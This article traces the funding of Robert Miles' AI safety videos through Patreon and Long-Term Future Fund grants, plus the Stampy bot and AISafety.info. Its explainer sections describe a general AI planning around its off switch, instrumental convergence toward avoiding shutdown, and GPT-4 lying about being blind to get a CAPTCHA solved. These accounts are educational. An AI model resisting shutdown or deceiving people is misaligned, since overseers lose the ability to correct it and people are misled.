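# Patreon funding of Robert Miles' AI safety videos since 2017

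## Who Robert Miles is and why he asked viewers for money

Robert Miles is a British science communicator who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, which is research on making advanced AI systems do what people intend and not cause serious harm. He launched his own channel in 2017, and since that year some of his viewers have helped pay for it through Patreon, a website where patrons make recurring payments, called pledges, to a creator, usually monthly. From 2019 Miles also received grants, chiefly from the Long-Term Future Fund, which gave mostly small sums to people and projects working on AI and other catastrophic risks. The fund grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and pay for the most effective ways of doing good.

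Miles studied computer science at the University of Nottingham. According to the podcaster Soroush Pour, who interviewed him in November 2023, Miles was first convinced to take the dangers of AI seriously by the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about them early and insistently. He began explaining the subject on camera for Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computer science that he does not own. TheTVDB's online catalogue entry *Concrete Problems in AI Safety (Paper)* (2020) gives one episode's air date as 16 June 2017. In the nine-minute episode, Miles goes through a research paper on practical ways machine-learning systems can misbehave. AI safety "isn't just Rob Miles' hobby horse", according to the blurb, so regular viewers presumably already associated him with the subject.

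Miles continued on his own channel. Its description, as reproduced by the aggregator Upcarta, offers videos about AI safety research "for everyone". When he applied to the Long-Term Future Fund in 2019, he wrote that he wanted to reach a narrower group of intelligent, technically minded young people and persuade them that AI safety was a real field that had many hard open problems and was hiring. He also wanted to give researchers something to send curious friends instead of a technical paper. Making the videos would help him personally too, because it would force him to read the papers and he hoped to become a researcher himself.

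He soon became known outside Computerphile. The organisers of *Engineering Safe AI*, a Cambridge meetup series, billed him in their talks.cam notice for the launch event as "known from Computerphile and his own YouTube channel". He also read a weekly research digest aloud for The Alignment Newsletter Podcast and helped research organisations explain their work.

### What he explains

Miles summarized the case for AI safety research in an interview with Spencer Greenberg, Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021). He argued that AI systems will grow more capable and take on more responsibility, so they will have a very large effect on the future, good or bad. Yet nobody has a convincing technical argument that current methods will produce systems that reliably do what people want. Miles thinks a bad outcome is the default, but he said the case for the research doesn't depend on that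 belief.

Much of the research concerns alignment, the problem of giving a system the right goals. A weak system with the wrong goals is mostly a nuisance, but a powerful one is dangerous. Greenberg compared this to sloppy steering in a car, which hardly matters at five miles an hour but kills people at 150.

Miles' own example starts with AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go far better than any human. AlphaGo is a narrow system that only picks moves on a Go board, so its opponents lose nothing more than a game. A general system could act in many kinds of situation, and its goal might differ a little from what its makers meant. The makers of an ordinary faulty program would switch it off and correct the goal. But a general system can predict that someone will reach for the off switch, work out that this would block its goal, and plan around it, much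 as AlphaGo plans around an opponent's strong move. It needs no fear or malice to do this, only a goal and enough skill at planning. Researchers call the opposite property, a readiness to accept correction, corrigibility. The Long-Term Future Fund (2020) credits Miles with coming up with the word.

### How a pledge reaches a creator

The musician Jack Conte and the developer Sam Yam founded Patreon in 2013, when Conte was looking for a way to live off his YouTube videos. A creator opens a page and usually sets up tiers, which are price levels with different benefits. A patron picks a tier, and Patreon charges the patron's card or PayPal account every month or, for some creators, for each finished work. Patreon deducts its commission and a processing fee and adds the rest to the creator's balance. It takes a small payout fee when the creator moves the balance to a bank account. A patron can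 cancel at any time.

Patreon's commission depends on when the creator joined. Tubefilter's *Patreon Launches 3 New Creator Plans* (March 2019) reported that newcomers to the main plan would soon pay 8%, while existing creators would keep their 5% commission and their old processing rates. Patreon's *What is the Founders plan?* gives the cut-off as 7 May 2019. Creators who publish a page today pay 10%. Miles had patrons well before the cut-off, so he should pay 5% if he has kept his page published and has not changed plan.

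A change of currency complicates matters, and a British creator might well have made one. Patreon lists it among the changes that end the Founders plan. But Patreon's *Creator fees overview*, a longer guide, has such creators keeping the 5% commission and losing only the cheaper processing rates. On the terms in the longer guide, this is what would arrive in a creator's balance from a single card payment, before tax:

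| Monthly pledge | Founders plan, paid in dollars | Founders plan, switched to pounds | Standard plan for new creators, paid in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $4.37 | £4.23 | $4.06 |
| 10 | $9.04 | £8.81 | $8.41 |
| 20 | $18.38 | £17.97 | $17.12 |

The assumed processing fees are 1.6% plus 30 cents in the first column, 3.4% plus 35 pence in the second, and 2.9% plus 30 cents in the third. If a patron pays in a different currency from the creator's, the creator loses another 2.5%. The creator can receive much less from pledges made through the iPhone app, because Apple takes 30% of eligible purchases, or $1.50 of a $5 pledge, before Patreon takes its commission.

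In December 2017, during the channel's first year, Patreon announced that it would add processing fees to patrons' bills instead of taking them out of pledges. As Morris (2017) explained in *Patreon's Fee Change Stokes the Ire of Creators*, this moved much of the burden from creators to their supporters. The fee was 2.9% plus 35 cents, so someone pledging $1 would have paid $1.38 and someone pledging $5 about $5.50. Because the 35 cents was the same for every pledge, it weighed most on small ones. Creators protested that the change punished their smallest donors, and some lost small pledges before Patreon dropped the plan. A platform decision like this affects all of a creator's patrons at once, so even a creator with hundreds of them, who could easily absorb the loss of one, is exposed to it.

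### When Miles started asking

Miles has had patrons since 2017, but his interviews and his funders' reports don't include the exact day his page opened, its tiers or what he promised patrons there. The one benefit he described to Greenberg in 2021 was early access to a Discord chat server, which he planned to open to other viewers later. The videos were free for anyone to watch, so patrons were paying mainly for them to be made and got little that other viewers didn't.

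Outsiders cannot easily find the rest of the funding history. Patreon creators can hide the number of pledges they receive, their total value, or both, according to Book and Sword's *Are 80% of Patreon Pledges Hidden?* About 40% of the creators visible to Graphtreon, a site that tracks Patreon, hide their earnings.

In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, from September 2025, Abramovitch and Austin (2025) tried to work out what various channels achieved for their money. Miles replied that their figure for his funding was much too high. He wrote that he had funded his early work himself and that he thought he only "started asking for money" in 2018, when he got about $40,000 for a year. This seems at first to contradict a start in 2017.

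He was almost certainly talking about grants. The sum is close to the $39,000 that the Long-Term Future Fund awarded him in 2019, when the fund's managers mentioned that he had also applied in the previous round. That round funded an event timed to follow NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference held each December, which puts his first application in late 2018. The date in his comment therefore fits his grant applications well and may have nothing to do with Patreon. He was writing from memory and admitted that he had not kept good track of his grants.

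"Self-funded" is harder to reconcile with a year or more of pledges. The pledges may have been too small at first to cover Miles' living costs, or he may have thought of them as his own earnings and used "funding" only for money from institutions. Either way, it is fairly clear that he began at his own expense, gained patrons during the first year, and then turned to grant-makers.

### The argument for patronage

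Miles explained in the Clearer Thinking interview why he preferred this kind of income. Advertisers pay for attention, so a creator who depends on them has to seek as many viewers as possible, even if the work suffers. He saw the same problem in commercial television, and argued that documentaries from the BBC or PBS, the American public broadcaster, could be much better because they didn't rely on advertising money. His patrons and his grant put him in a similar position. YouTube was "not a source of income" for him, and he treated it as free video hosting.

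That freedom mattered because Miles worked slowly and often threw a video away when it was partly made. He saw no reason to make a video if he could recommend somebody else's on the same topic, so each of his had to be the best available. He said YouTube wants creators to upload very regularly and cares much less about quality. It would be hard to make a living there by releasing a few videos a year at unpredictable intervals.

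The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave Miles a grant, saw the same priorities in his videos. In its 2020 report, the fund described him as working full-time on video and judged that he did not sacrifice good explanations for views. The fund was explaining its own grant, so it was not a neutral judge, but it had no need to praise him for this in particular.

The claim about depth is the weaker part of his argument. Miles told Greenberg that people overestimate how much a subject has to be simplified, and that there is demand for detailed explanation. Some of his technical videos had drawn hundreds of thousands of views. If that many people want the detail, advertising might have paid for it too, but it would not have paid for the time between videos or the drafts he discarded.

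Patronage sets no deadlines, because patrons pay every month whether or not a video appears. Miles said he ran the channel "pretty poorly", blamed perfectionism and called his release schedule very sporadic. In one twelve-month stretch around 2020, he put out four videos on his own channel and made three more with Computerphile, while well-known explainers such as 3Blue1Brown and CGP Grey each released about ten polished videos. Some of the gap comes from his other work for the field and from the difficulty of explaining research that is still new. But the BBC and PBS, which also have funding from sources other than advertising, have commissioning editors and broadcast dates, and Miles had neither.

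Patrons can leave, which puts mild pressure on a creator. A patron who pays $5 a month loses little by staying through a quiet spell, and many people forget small subscriptions. Those who do pay attention have presumably signed up because they like long, careful videos, so the way to please them differs from the way to please an algorithm. The risk is that during a long silence, patrons who have been patient for months may cancel around the same time.

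Miles also pointed out that Patreon, as its name suggests, revived the old arrangement of patronage. Artists usually depended on a few rich patrons, but a creator can now depend on many people who each pay a little, which gives the creator more power. No single $5 patron can tell Miles what to make, whereas a large backer's opinion carries weight even when it comes without conditions. When the Long-Term Future Fund made its 2019 grant, it left him free to pursue a collaboration he had proposed with a group developing AI safety teaching material, but told him it did not think this was the best use of his talent.

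He relied on both kinds of patron. His supporters' Discord server had about a hundred members when he spoke to Greenberg. The fund's 2020 grant alone was $60,000. He would have needed more than 1,100 patrons pledging $5 a month to net that much in a year, even at the Founders rates.

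## How much came from patrons and how much from grants

The grants are much easier to trace than the pledges. Between 2019 and 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund gave Miles four grants totaling $302,575 for his own work.

| Date | Sum | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | $39,000 | Video content on AI alignment |
| September 2020 | $60,000 | Videos on AI safety, and communication and media support for AI safety organisations |
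| January 2022 | $82,000 | None given in the fund's payout reports |
| July 2023 | $121,575 | One-year stipend, contractors and other expenses for communications and outreach |

Three of these grants appear in the fund's payout reports, where its managers list their awards and explain some of them. The $82,000 grant is less certain. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, in *December 2021*, listed the awards for the second half of 2021, and Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, listed those from January 2022 onward, but neither list includes it. Recipients could ask the fund not to report on them, and 52 did so in the later period. But the later report names Miles as the recipient of a different grant, so a wish for privacy seems unlikely to explain the omission. The award may have been missed between one report and the next. Without it, his total would be $220,575.

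The table excludes a $54,962 grant awarded in March 2023 because it paid for other people's work, namely additional fellows at AISafety.info, a question-and-answer website that grew out of Miles' channel.

In 2025 Miles used an AI research tool to add up his grants, and the result was about $300,000. That is close to the total above, but the tool presumably relied on the same public records. Miles had expected a higher figure.

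### Why the fund paid

Oliver Habryka, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, recommended the first two grants. His first reason in the fund's *April 2019* (2019) report was that skill in making videos was scarce. Many people were writing explanations of how to improve the long-term future, but Miles was the only person Habryka knew who had put serious effort into getting better at video. Miles' channel averaged about 20,000 views a video at the time, and his appearances on Computerphile often passed 100,000. Other organisations could also use his skill, and he was already helping some of them make videos about their ideas.

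Habryka also liked how Miles presented AI safety. He considered it mostly a computer science problem, and Miles treated it as one, without making it a political cause or dividing machine-learning researchers into good and bad. A technical audience could then see it as part of their own profession. Habryka valued Miles' care for accuracy and was reassured that Miles often asked people at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute which concepts needed better explanations. He didn't expect Miles to risk the field's reputation on his own initiative.

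These are mostly judgements of quality and character, and view counts were the only numbers Habryka offered in support. He did at least disagree publicly with Miles about the teaching-material collaboration, for which Miles had specifically requested money in the previous round. Habryka was sceptical of the product that the group, RAISE, was trying to build, and preferred Miles to make his own videos and lend his skills to other organisations.

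By September 2020, average views had grown about fivefold, and Habryka treated the second grant mostly as a renewal. The Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) report shows that Miles' $60,000 was the largest award to an individual in a round of $394,200. Habryka's main worry was that the videos might make the field grow too quickly, which could make it harder to coordinate, spread bad ideas, and draw in people who lacked the background to contribute much. He put the chance that growth was harmful at the time at 5% or more, and trusted Miles to change course if it turned out to be.

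*May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) discusses the broader 2023 grant at length, as one of six chosen from 141 awards. The grant gave Miles a stipend of $71,000 and about $50,000 for contractors and other costs. Besides the videos, it supported podcast appearances, help for researchers with their own communication, an online community and the question-and-answer website. The managers thought this cheap because Miles, like other people who understood both the technical work and communication, could have earned substantially more elsewhere.

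The low stipend was partly Miles's own doing. According to Bergal and colleagues, managers often aimed to pay about 70% of what a grantee would earn in industry. They were more willing to cut a request that looked too high than to raise one that looked too low, so applicants who asked for little tended to get little. Miles said in 2025 that he was apparently not good at asking for money.

The fund's managers had two reservations about the 2023 grant but made it anyway. Zhang doubted that the other projects were worth as much as the videos, although the manager who investigated the application still rated them well above the fund's borderline grants. Miles had also gone about a year without a new video, until he released a long one shortly before the write-up.

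### What is known about the pledges

Neither Miles in his interviews nor the fund in its reports said how many patrons he had or how much they pledged in total each month, before or after Patreon's fees, so his income from pledges is unknown.

The closest figure to a patron count is the "hundred people" Miles mentioned to Clearer Thinking in May 2021 when describing his patrons' Discord server. He probably had more patrons than that, since many people support a video channel without wanting to chat about it, but the remark doesn't indicate how many more.

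Zhang and colleagues called the fund his "first significant funder". If they counted patrons as funders, the pledges must have been small before 2019. But grant-makers usually mean institutions by "funder", so this is weak evidence.

In a 2023 grant application, about six years after his first patrons signed up, Miles still asked for a year's stipend, which he probably wouldn't have needed if pledges already paid him a good salary. The pledges may still have covered equipment or supplemented a low stipend.

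### The grants converted into pledges

The pledges are unknown, but to match the grants they would have had to average about $4,800 a month. That is $302,575 spread over the 63 months from the first grant, in April 2019, to June 2024, when the last, a one-year grant, would have ended. Before fees, Miles would have needed about 960 patrons at $5 each, or 480 at $10. After fees at the Founders rates, he would have needed about 1,100 at $5. Without the uncertain $82,000, the grants average $3,500 a month, equal to 700 patrons at $5 before fees.

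This average doesn't show how steeply funding rose. The next table spreads each grant over the months until the following grant, and the last grant over the one year it covers.

| Period | Grant | Average per month | Equivalent in $5 patrons, before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to August 2020 | $39,000 | $2,294 | 459 |
| September 2020 to December 2021 | $60,000 | $3,750 | 750 |
| January 2022 to June 2023 | $82,000 | $4,556 | 911 |
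| July 2023 to June 2024 | $121,575 | $10,131 | 2,026 |

The last row includes money for contractors and expenses. Miles' stipend alone was about $5,900 a month. It would still take nearly 1,200 patrons giving $5 a month to match that.

The remark about the Discord server belongs to the second period. A hundred patrons paying $5 a month would have brought in $500 a month before fees, about an eighth of the grant's monthly value. To match the grant, each would have had to pledge $37.50 a month. These figures are only a guide to scale, since the number of patrons and their average pledge could both have been much higher. A few hundred patrons at ordinary pledge levels would not have matched the grants after 2020, but a thousand or more might have. Before April 2019, patrons contributed more than the fund, which had not yet paid him anything.

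### Monthly pledges and lump sums

Miles had to apply again for each grant, and 16 to 18 months passed between one grant and the next. He recalls that the first was meant to last a year, in which case it would have run out about five months before the second arrived. Patreon pledges were probably most useful in gaps like that one, even if they were small, because they came in every month without an application until the patron cancelled.

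When the fund had money, it could respond fairly quickly. Bergal and colleagues put its median response time in 2022 and early 2023 at 29 days. A single grant could give Miles as much as he might have taken years to raise from new patrons, and he could commit to paying a contractor knowing the money was available.

The fund's own income was erratic. During the 2019 round, an unexpected donation of about $715,000 led the managers to reopen applications for two weeks, and they paid out $875,150. By 2022 the fund got about 45% of its money from one large grant-maker, Open Philanthropy. Funding for this kind of work shrank at the end of that year, and the managers raised their standard for grants. They estimated that they would have rejected 28% of their earlier 2022 grants under the new standard.

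Miles' largest grant came while the fund was short of money. In early July 2023 it had just under $1 million in reserve, or about a month's spending, and had put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that met its new, higher standard. Excluding applications it rejected at first glance, the fund approved half of those it received between January 2022 and April 2023, and fewer than a quarter over the next 11 months. Miles had a strong record and was approved, but a refusal would have cost him about $10,000 a month at once. Patrons seldom all leave at the same time, unless the platform does something like the fee change Patreon tried in 2017.

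The grants involved more paperwork than Patreon pledges but left Miles almost as much freedom over his videos. In 2019 Habryka wrote that a grantee only had to spend the money in some way on the project in the application and meet the legal requirements of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that then housed the fund. The 2023 grant went through Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor, or organisation that receives and administers money for projects without their own charity. Patrons don't ask for a budget, so Miles could spend pledges as he liked, whether on rent or a microphone.

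The biggest difference was who decided. A handful of managers chose the fund's grants by discussion and voting, and Zhang and colleagues wrote that they generally leaned towards a grant if one manager was very excited and the others were more neutral. Habryka's enthusiasm in 2019 and 2020 therefore probably had a lot of influence. The charity could still refuse a grant the managers had chosen, as it did with another individual's in the 2019 round because the request did not meet its legal requirements. On Patreon, hundreds of people can each make a small decision without persuading anyone else. Patrons may not know whether a video describes the research correctly, though, whereas the managers knew the field and could ask the researchers.

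Small donors also helped pay for the grants. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered the fund $2 for every $1 that small donors gave, up to $3.5 million, and donors gave enough to claim all of it. Someone with $5 could pledge it to Miles on Patreon or give it to the fund, where the match would turn it into $15 and the managers would decide where it went. Miles' grant was about 2.3% of what the fund paid out between May 2023 and March 2024, so on average only 34 cents of that $15 would have reached him. Patreon was the better route for anyone who mainly wanted more of his videos.

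### Miles' funding since 2024

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes recommendations for donors, rated Miles' need for money as low in 2025. As far as he knew, Miles had no urgent need but would have to reapply soon. Mowshowitz thought the videos were very good for what they cost and said donors should certainly fund them, although he was not the intended audience. He advised donors to check that they were happy with the cost per view.

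The word "reapply" suggests that Miles was living on a time-limited grant in 2025, a year after the last grant in the table should have ended. He could have made the 2023 money last longer, or another funder could have given him a grant. Another grant would also explain why he remembered receiving more than the research tool had found, but Mowshowitz did not name a funder or an amount.

Miles can no longer seek another grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. It takes neither applications nor donations, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, and the Transformative AI Fund has replaced it. EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) dates the new fund's launch announcement to 11 August 2026. The old fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million by EA Funds' count, and Miles' four grants were less than 1% of that.

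The managers closed the fund because they wanted to do other work. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that AI safety had few other funders when the fund began, but several now make many grants. Some of the awards that the post's author had found most exciting, including grants to individuals, had also caused legal complications and taken a disproportionate amount of time. Miles' early grants were of this kind. The outgoing team did not let its successors use the old name, so that donors would judge the new fund on its own record.

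The old managers are to oversee the distribution of up to three-quarters of the remaining money, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme that Habryka started. Evaluators rank the projects, and each funder chooses which evaluators to follow. Individuals and people outside the United States can apply, and the organisers expect to hold a round about every three months. Habryka has supported Miles before, but he would have less say over a new application from Miles than he had in 2019.

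The rest of the balance goes to the Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $1 million. EA Funds expects the fund's grants to be typically below $150,000, and all four of Miles' grants were smaller than that. But the new fund mainly backs early-stage projects. Miles' channel dates from 2017, so he would probably have to propose something new to get money from it.

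## The videos and the Stampy project that the money helped to sustain

According to *AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles* (Byford and Miles, 2021), Miles spent most of his working time on his YouTube channel. He had an audience before he had any videos because he had mentioned the new channel on Computerphile, as he told Shapira in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, an interview from August 2025. He thinks a thousand people subscribed before the channel had a thousand views in total. His first patrons presumably came from the same audience.

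### The videos

The main early series explained *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the paper Miles had introduced on Computerphile in 2017, to viewers with little or no technical knowledge. One problem the paper describes is unwanted side effects. A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to avoid a vase in its path, because its goal doesn't include the vase. Listing everything the robot must not break would not fix this, because the list could never be completed.

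Other videos explain more general ideas, and Pour singled out Miles' treatment of several that most introductions leave out. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system of any intelligence can have almost any goal, so a machine won't become kind just by becoming more intelligent. Instrumental convergence means that systems with quite different goals tend to seek the same things along the way, such as money, computing power or protection from being switched off. Inner misalignment happens when a system learns a different goal in training from the one its makers rewarded. For example, a game-playing program rewarded for reaching a coin that always lies at the far end of a level may learn to run to the far end rather than to the coin, and nobody will notice the difference until the coin is moved.

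Instrumental convergence is hard to follow without the idea of an agent, which is anything that has a goal and picks actions to reach it. With Byford, Miles began with a thermostat. Its goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, and if someone warms the room, it turns on the air conditioning, so in a sense it resists the change. Miles admitted that there is little point in treating a thermostat as an agent, since ordinary engineering describes it just as well, but it is the simplest case. He went on to a chess program, whose goal is checkmate and whose actions are moves, and then to systems that act in the real world. By then a listener knows the structure and only has to apply it to a larger setting.

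Miles has also always made videos that answer bad arguments. The best known is probably *10 Reasons to Ignore AI Safety*, which runs 16 minutes and dates from about 2020, according to the YouTube listing *Robert Miles AI Safety*. An 18-minute general introduction, *Intro to AI Safety, Remastered*, followed about a year later.

In 2023, days after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, Miles made a Computerphile video about it. *Curb your AI safety*, by lethalintelligence, recalls that he worried in the video that AI companies would get into an arms race. His own channel was then quiet until *AI Ruined My Year* (2024), a long video about what had happened since his last one.

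That video is a good example of how Miles explains technical results. Researchers had asked whether language models have a theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people know and don't know. Miles explains this with the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use with young children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who answers "the box" knows where the marble is but hasn't separated that from what Sally knows. GPT-4 showed this kind of understanding, while the earlier GPT-3.5 did not.

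The video also covers an experiment in which GPT-4 used the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether the customer was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it needed help because it was blind. A lie like that works only if the other person doesn't know the truth, which is why the Sally and Anne test for small children matters to people who study the dangers of AI.

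Neither example needs any mathematics. Miles told Shapira that the core ideas of AI safety are not complicated and he can simplify them a lot, but he can't bring himself to say a false sentence in a video. He attributed his skill to a lot of practice answering strangers' questions on Reddit, where he could see when people got bored or lost.

His latest video with a clear date is *AI Safety Career Advice!*, which runs for nearly 24 minutes and came out around May 2025. The title fits a change he described to Shapira that August. He still found the technical questions most interesting, but he now thought that what people did about AI mattered more, so his work had become "small p political". He was planning videos that would each rebut a claim he kept hearing. A video on his second channel argued that no rule guarantees that humanity will face only problems it is equipped to solve, and he kept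 wondering whether to move that video to the main channel.

It is hard to give a full count of the videos for each year. The best-documented period is the year around 2020, when Miles made seven, including those for Computerphile. There was later a gap of about a year before *AI Ruined My Year*. The dated examples suggest that he moved towards longer videos. An early Computerphile video, *AI Safety*, from 2015 or 2016, was six minutes long.

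The count also misses work that appeared elsewhere. Miles produced the newsletter behind The Alignment Newsletter Podcast with the researcher Rohin Shah. According to Byford and Miles, he also helped research organisations with their communication, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. He also narrates the popular animated channel Rational Animations. Patrons who joined for his own videos might not have noticed this work, although their pledges helped to pay for the time he spent on it.

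### The 2020 dispute over his output

Readers of the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 report argued in the comments about whether Miles was making enough videos. One was surprised to find only four from the previous year, but after adding three for Computerphile and looking up other people who make explainer videos alone, decided that Miles' output was fairly standard.

The comparison included only highly produced videos. Besides the ten each from 3Blue1Brown and CGP Grey, the commenter counted fourteen from the science channel Veritasium and nineteen that Vi Hart, who makes videos about mathematics, produced in her first year. The commenter thought Miles could fill the gaps between his main videos with question-and-answer livestreams and other small pieces, and might also make somewhat more main videos.

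Another reader doubted the figures, saying that 3Blue1Brown had made about 100 good videos since 2015, closer to twenty a year than ten. This reader also thought it plausible that Miles might be 50% to 100% more productive, rather than about 20% as suggested. The first commenter agreed that this was more reasonable. Both suspected that the year had been unusually slow for everyone, possibly because of the pandemic.

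Seven videos is low by any of these counts, even though the comparison favored Miles. It included his work for Computerphile, whose producers presumably did some of the filming and editing, but left out the other creators' livestreams and short extras.

A commenter defended him by pointing to his audience instead, and estimated that someone else would need three to ten years to build one as large. Hiring an established YouTuber to change subject might cost $300,000 to $1 million a year at first, because the YouTuber would risk losing existing viewers. Those numbers were guesses, but they help explain why a funder would pay for even four videos a year. They also support the critics' case, because more is lost by leaving an audience without new videos if that audience is hard to replace.

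### The patrons' server and its bot

By 2021 Miles worried that many people enjoyed his videos and then went on with their lives because there was no obvious next step, he told Clearer Thinking. YouTube's comments were a poor place for a long conversation, and they contained more questions than he had time to answer well.

Miles started the Discord server. The first hundred or so patrons to join discussed AI safety, recommended reading to one another and sometimes started projects together. Miles wanted to let in more people gradually to keep the conversation good.

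The main activity on the server involved a bot called Stampy, whose name refers to a stamp-collecting machine in an old Computerphile video. It worked in five steps:

1. Every few hours, Stampy copied a viewer's question from YouTube into a Discord channel.
2. Members discussed the question, and one of them wrote an answer.
3. The writer asked Stampy to post it.
4. Members who thought the answer was good enough put a stamp on it, which is a small picture attached to the message.
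5. When the answer had enough stamps, Stampy posted it as a reply on YouTube.

The replies went out semi-officially under Miles' videos, so he wanted some assurance of their quality. He weighted each member's stamps by that member's score, which depended on the stamps other people had put on the member's answers. Spencer Greenberg, who was interviewing him, compared this to PageRank, the method Google first used to rank websites, in which links from important sites count for more.

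Each score is a sum of other scores multiplied by known numbers, so the scores form a system of linear equations that can be solved even though everyone's score depends on everyone else's. Miles' program solved the equations all at once with NumPy, a standard mathematics library. He fixed his own score at one, which tied the whole system to his idea of a good answer.

In a made-up example with three members, Ana, Ben and Cal, each stamp adds a tenth of the giver's score to the writer's score. The real formula may have differed in its details.

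| Member | Stamps received | Equation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 from Miles, 4 from Ben | A = 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × B | 0.50 |
| Ben | 5 from Ana | B = 0.5 × A | 0.25 |
| Cal | 4 from Ben | C = 0.4 × B | 0.10 |

Substituting the second equation into the first gives A = 0.4 + 0.2 × A, so A is 0.5, and the other two scores follow. Miles' four stamps to Ana are worth 0.4, while Ben's four to Cal are worth only 0.1. If an answer needs stamps worth 0.6 before Stampy will post it, Ana and Cal can approve one together, Ben and Cal can't, and Miles can do it alone.

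Miles wasn't sure that the system strictly needed his fixed score. In this example it does, because without his four stamps the only solution is a score of zero for everybody. A formula that divided a fixed total among the members, as PageRank does, could work without it.

The method let Miles hand over most of the work and keep some control. He only had to stamp a few answers himself, and people whose judgement he trusted would gain influence, followed by the people they trusted. The drawback was that newcomers' stamps carried no weight, so even an expert who joined the server would have had to write answers for a while before gaining any influence.

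### From the bot to AISafety.info

The Stampy project's first writers and reviewers were volunteers from the community formed by Miles' patrons. The next stage needed people who could work on the answers full-time, and grants and other donations paid for them. By 2023 the project had become AISafety.info, and anyone could join Miles' Discord server to help.

According to AISafety.info's *What is this site about?*, the site covers the risk that future AI systems more capable than people will cause human extinction by acting in ways nobody intended. It doesn't campaign for any particular policy, and it tries to present all the main positions where researchers disagree.

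The first paid writers came through a three-month fellowship. *AI Safety Info distillation fellowship* offered places to up to five people, who would work with Miles and condense research into short answers with links to the sources. According to the announcement, most FAQs are either too long to search or too short to help, and an interactive page could avoid both problems. A second fellowship ran from July to October 2023 and paid $2,500 a month for full-time remote work.

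Miles started the project but did not run it from day to day. *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, a 2023 funding application from AISafety.info, lists him as quality control manager. Steven Kaas led the writers. A community manager known as plex had kept the project running for two and a half years, since about the time of the patrons' server. Chris Canal was to lead the software developers, who were still volunteering in their free time.

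The same application sets out the project's finances.

| Source | Sum | Purpose | Position in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHfHS (Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens), a grant-maker | About $46,000 | Writing fellowships | Received |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $54,000 | Writing fellowships | Received |
| Lightspeed Grants | $75,000 | Another fellowship | Offered |
| Lightspeed Grants | A larger sum | Software developers | Not accepted |
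| Open Philanthropy | Not stated | Not stated | Applied for |

Five fellows at $2,500 a month cost $37,500 for three months, so either of the first two sums would have covered a full fellowship and left money for other costs. Patreon pledges aren't on the list, but some may have supported the project indirectly by paying for Miles' time, as part of his own 2023 grant did. The project's money went through Ashgro, the fiscal sponsor that also handled that grant. In Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*, plex credits the sponsor with working out how to pay a team spread around the world.

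After the second fellowship, the team invited specialists to look at the site. *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* reported 280 finished answers and hundreds of drafts. The team planned a full launch later through a video on Miles' channel.

Some of the first readers had complaints. One said the opening section meant almost nothing to a beginner, because it mentioned increasingly capable AI systems without saying what they were capable of. Another found that the page filled up with open questions that were difficult to close. The team accepted both points. The first is more serious, since Miles is so good at avoiding that fault in his videos and the site was supposed to serve every kind of reader. Short answers written by many people don't easily build up an idea as carefully as a single speaker can when moving from a thermostat to a chess program.

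The team also worried that its work could lead some readers to build powerful AI. It warned in its funding application that readers might come away convinced that AI would be very powerful, but not that it would be hard to give it the right goals.

### The chatbot

The team could write answers to the common questions but not to all the rare ones, so it also built a chatbot. AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* describes the method, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The program searches a chosen collection of articles and blog posts on AI safety for passages relevant to the question and passes them to a language model, which writes a summary. The site shows the summary with links to the sources.

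The model sometimes makes things up, so readers need the links to check its answers. According to *AI Safety Chatbot*, the model always wrote the first answer in the prototype, but the program suggested follow-up questions below it that people had already answered, and showed those human-written answers on a darker background.

The first Stampy bot, in 2021, only relayed messages between viewers and patrons, so a person wrote every answer and several people judged it. The later chatbot could answer immediately at any hour, but nobody approved its answers before readers saw them.

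### The shortage of money

By 2025 Miles' role in AISafety.info was mostly advisory. Some of its writers had helped him with scripts, although this was not their main work. The project ran short of money that year and had to take several staff off the payroll.

*Keep Stampy Alive*, a public appeal for $40,000 by the Stampy's AI Safety Info team, opens with the warning that the project is "about to die". The team normally spent about $12,000 a month and had cut this to $6,000 with a skeleton crew. It promised to finish a video with Miles and an improved chatbot that would satisfy MIRI. With more money, it would also make short videos, translate articles and write more answers. The team expected $40,000 to last three or four months, which assumes a return to normal spending. At the reduced rate, the money would have lasted more than six months.

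The donation page of Stampy's AI Safety Info showed that the appeal had raised $375 by February 2026. By May the total was $395, enough for about two days at the reduced rate. A hundred patrons giving Miles $5 each would bring in more than that in a month.

Few people may have seen the appeal for donations, and many of those who did may have assumed that a larger funder would step in. The site also had less to offer a small donor. People who support Miles on Patreon know his face and voice and can look forward to the next video, whereas most people use a reference site once or twice and forget it. One donor to the project gave Miles' videos as the first reason for donating and mentioned Stampy second.

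The site was still online in June 2026, and it still described its team as a mixture of specialists and volunteers.

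## What the videos achieved and what they cost

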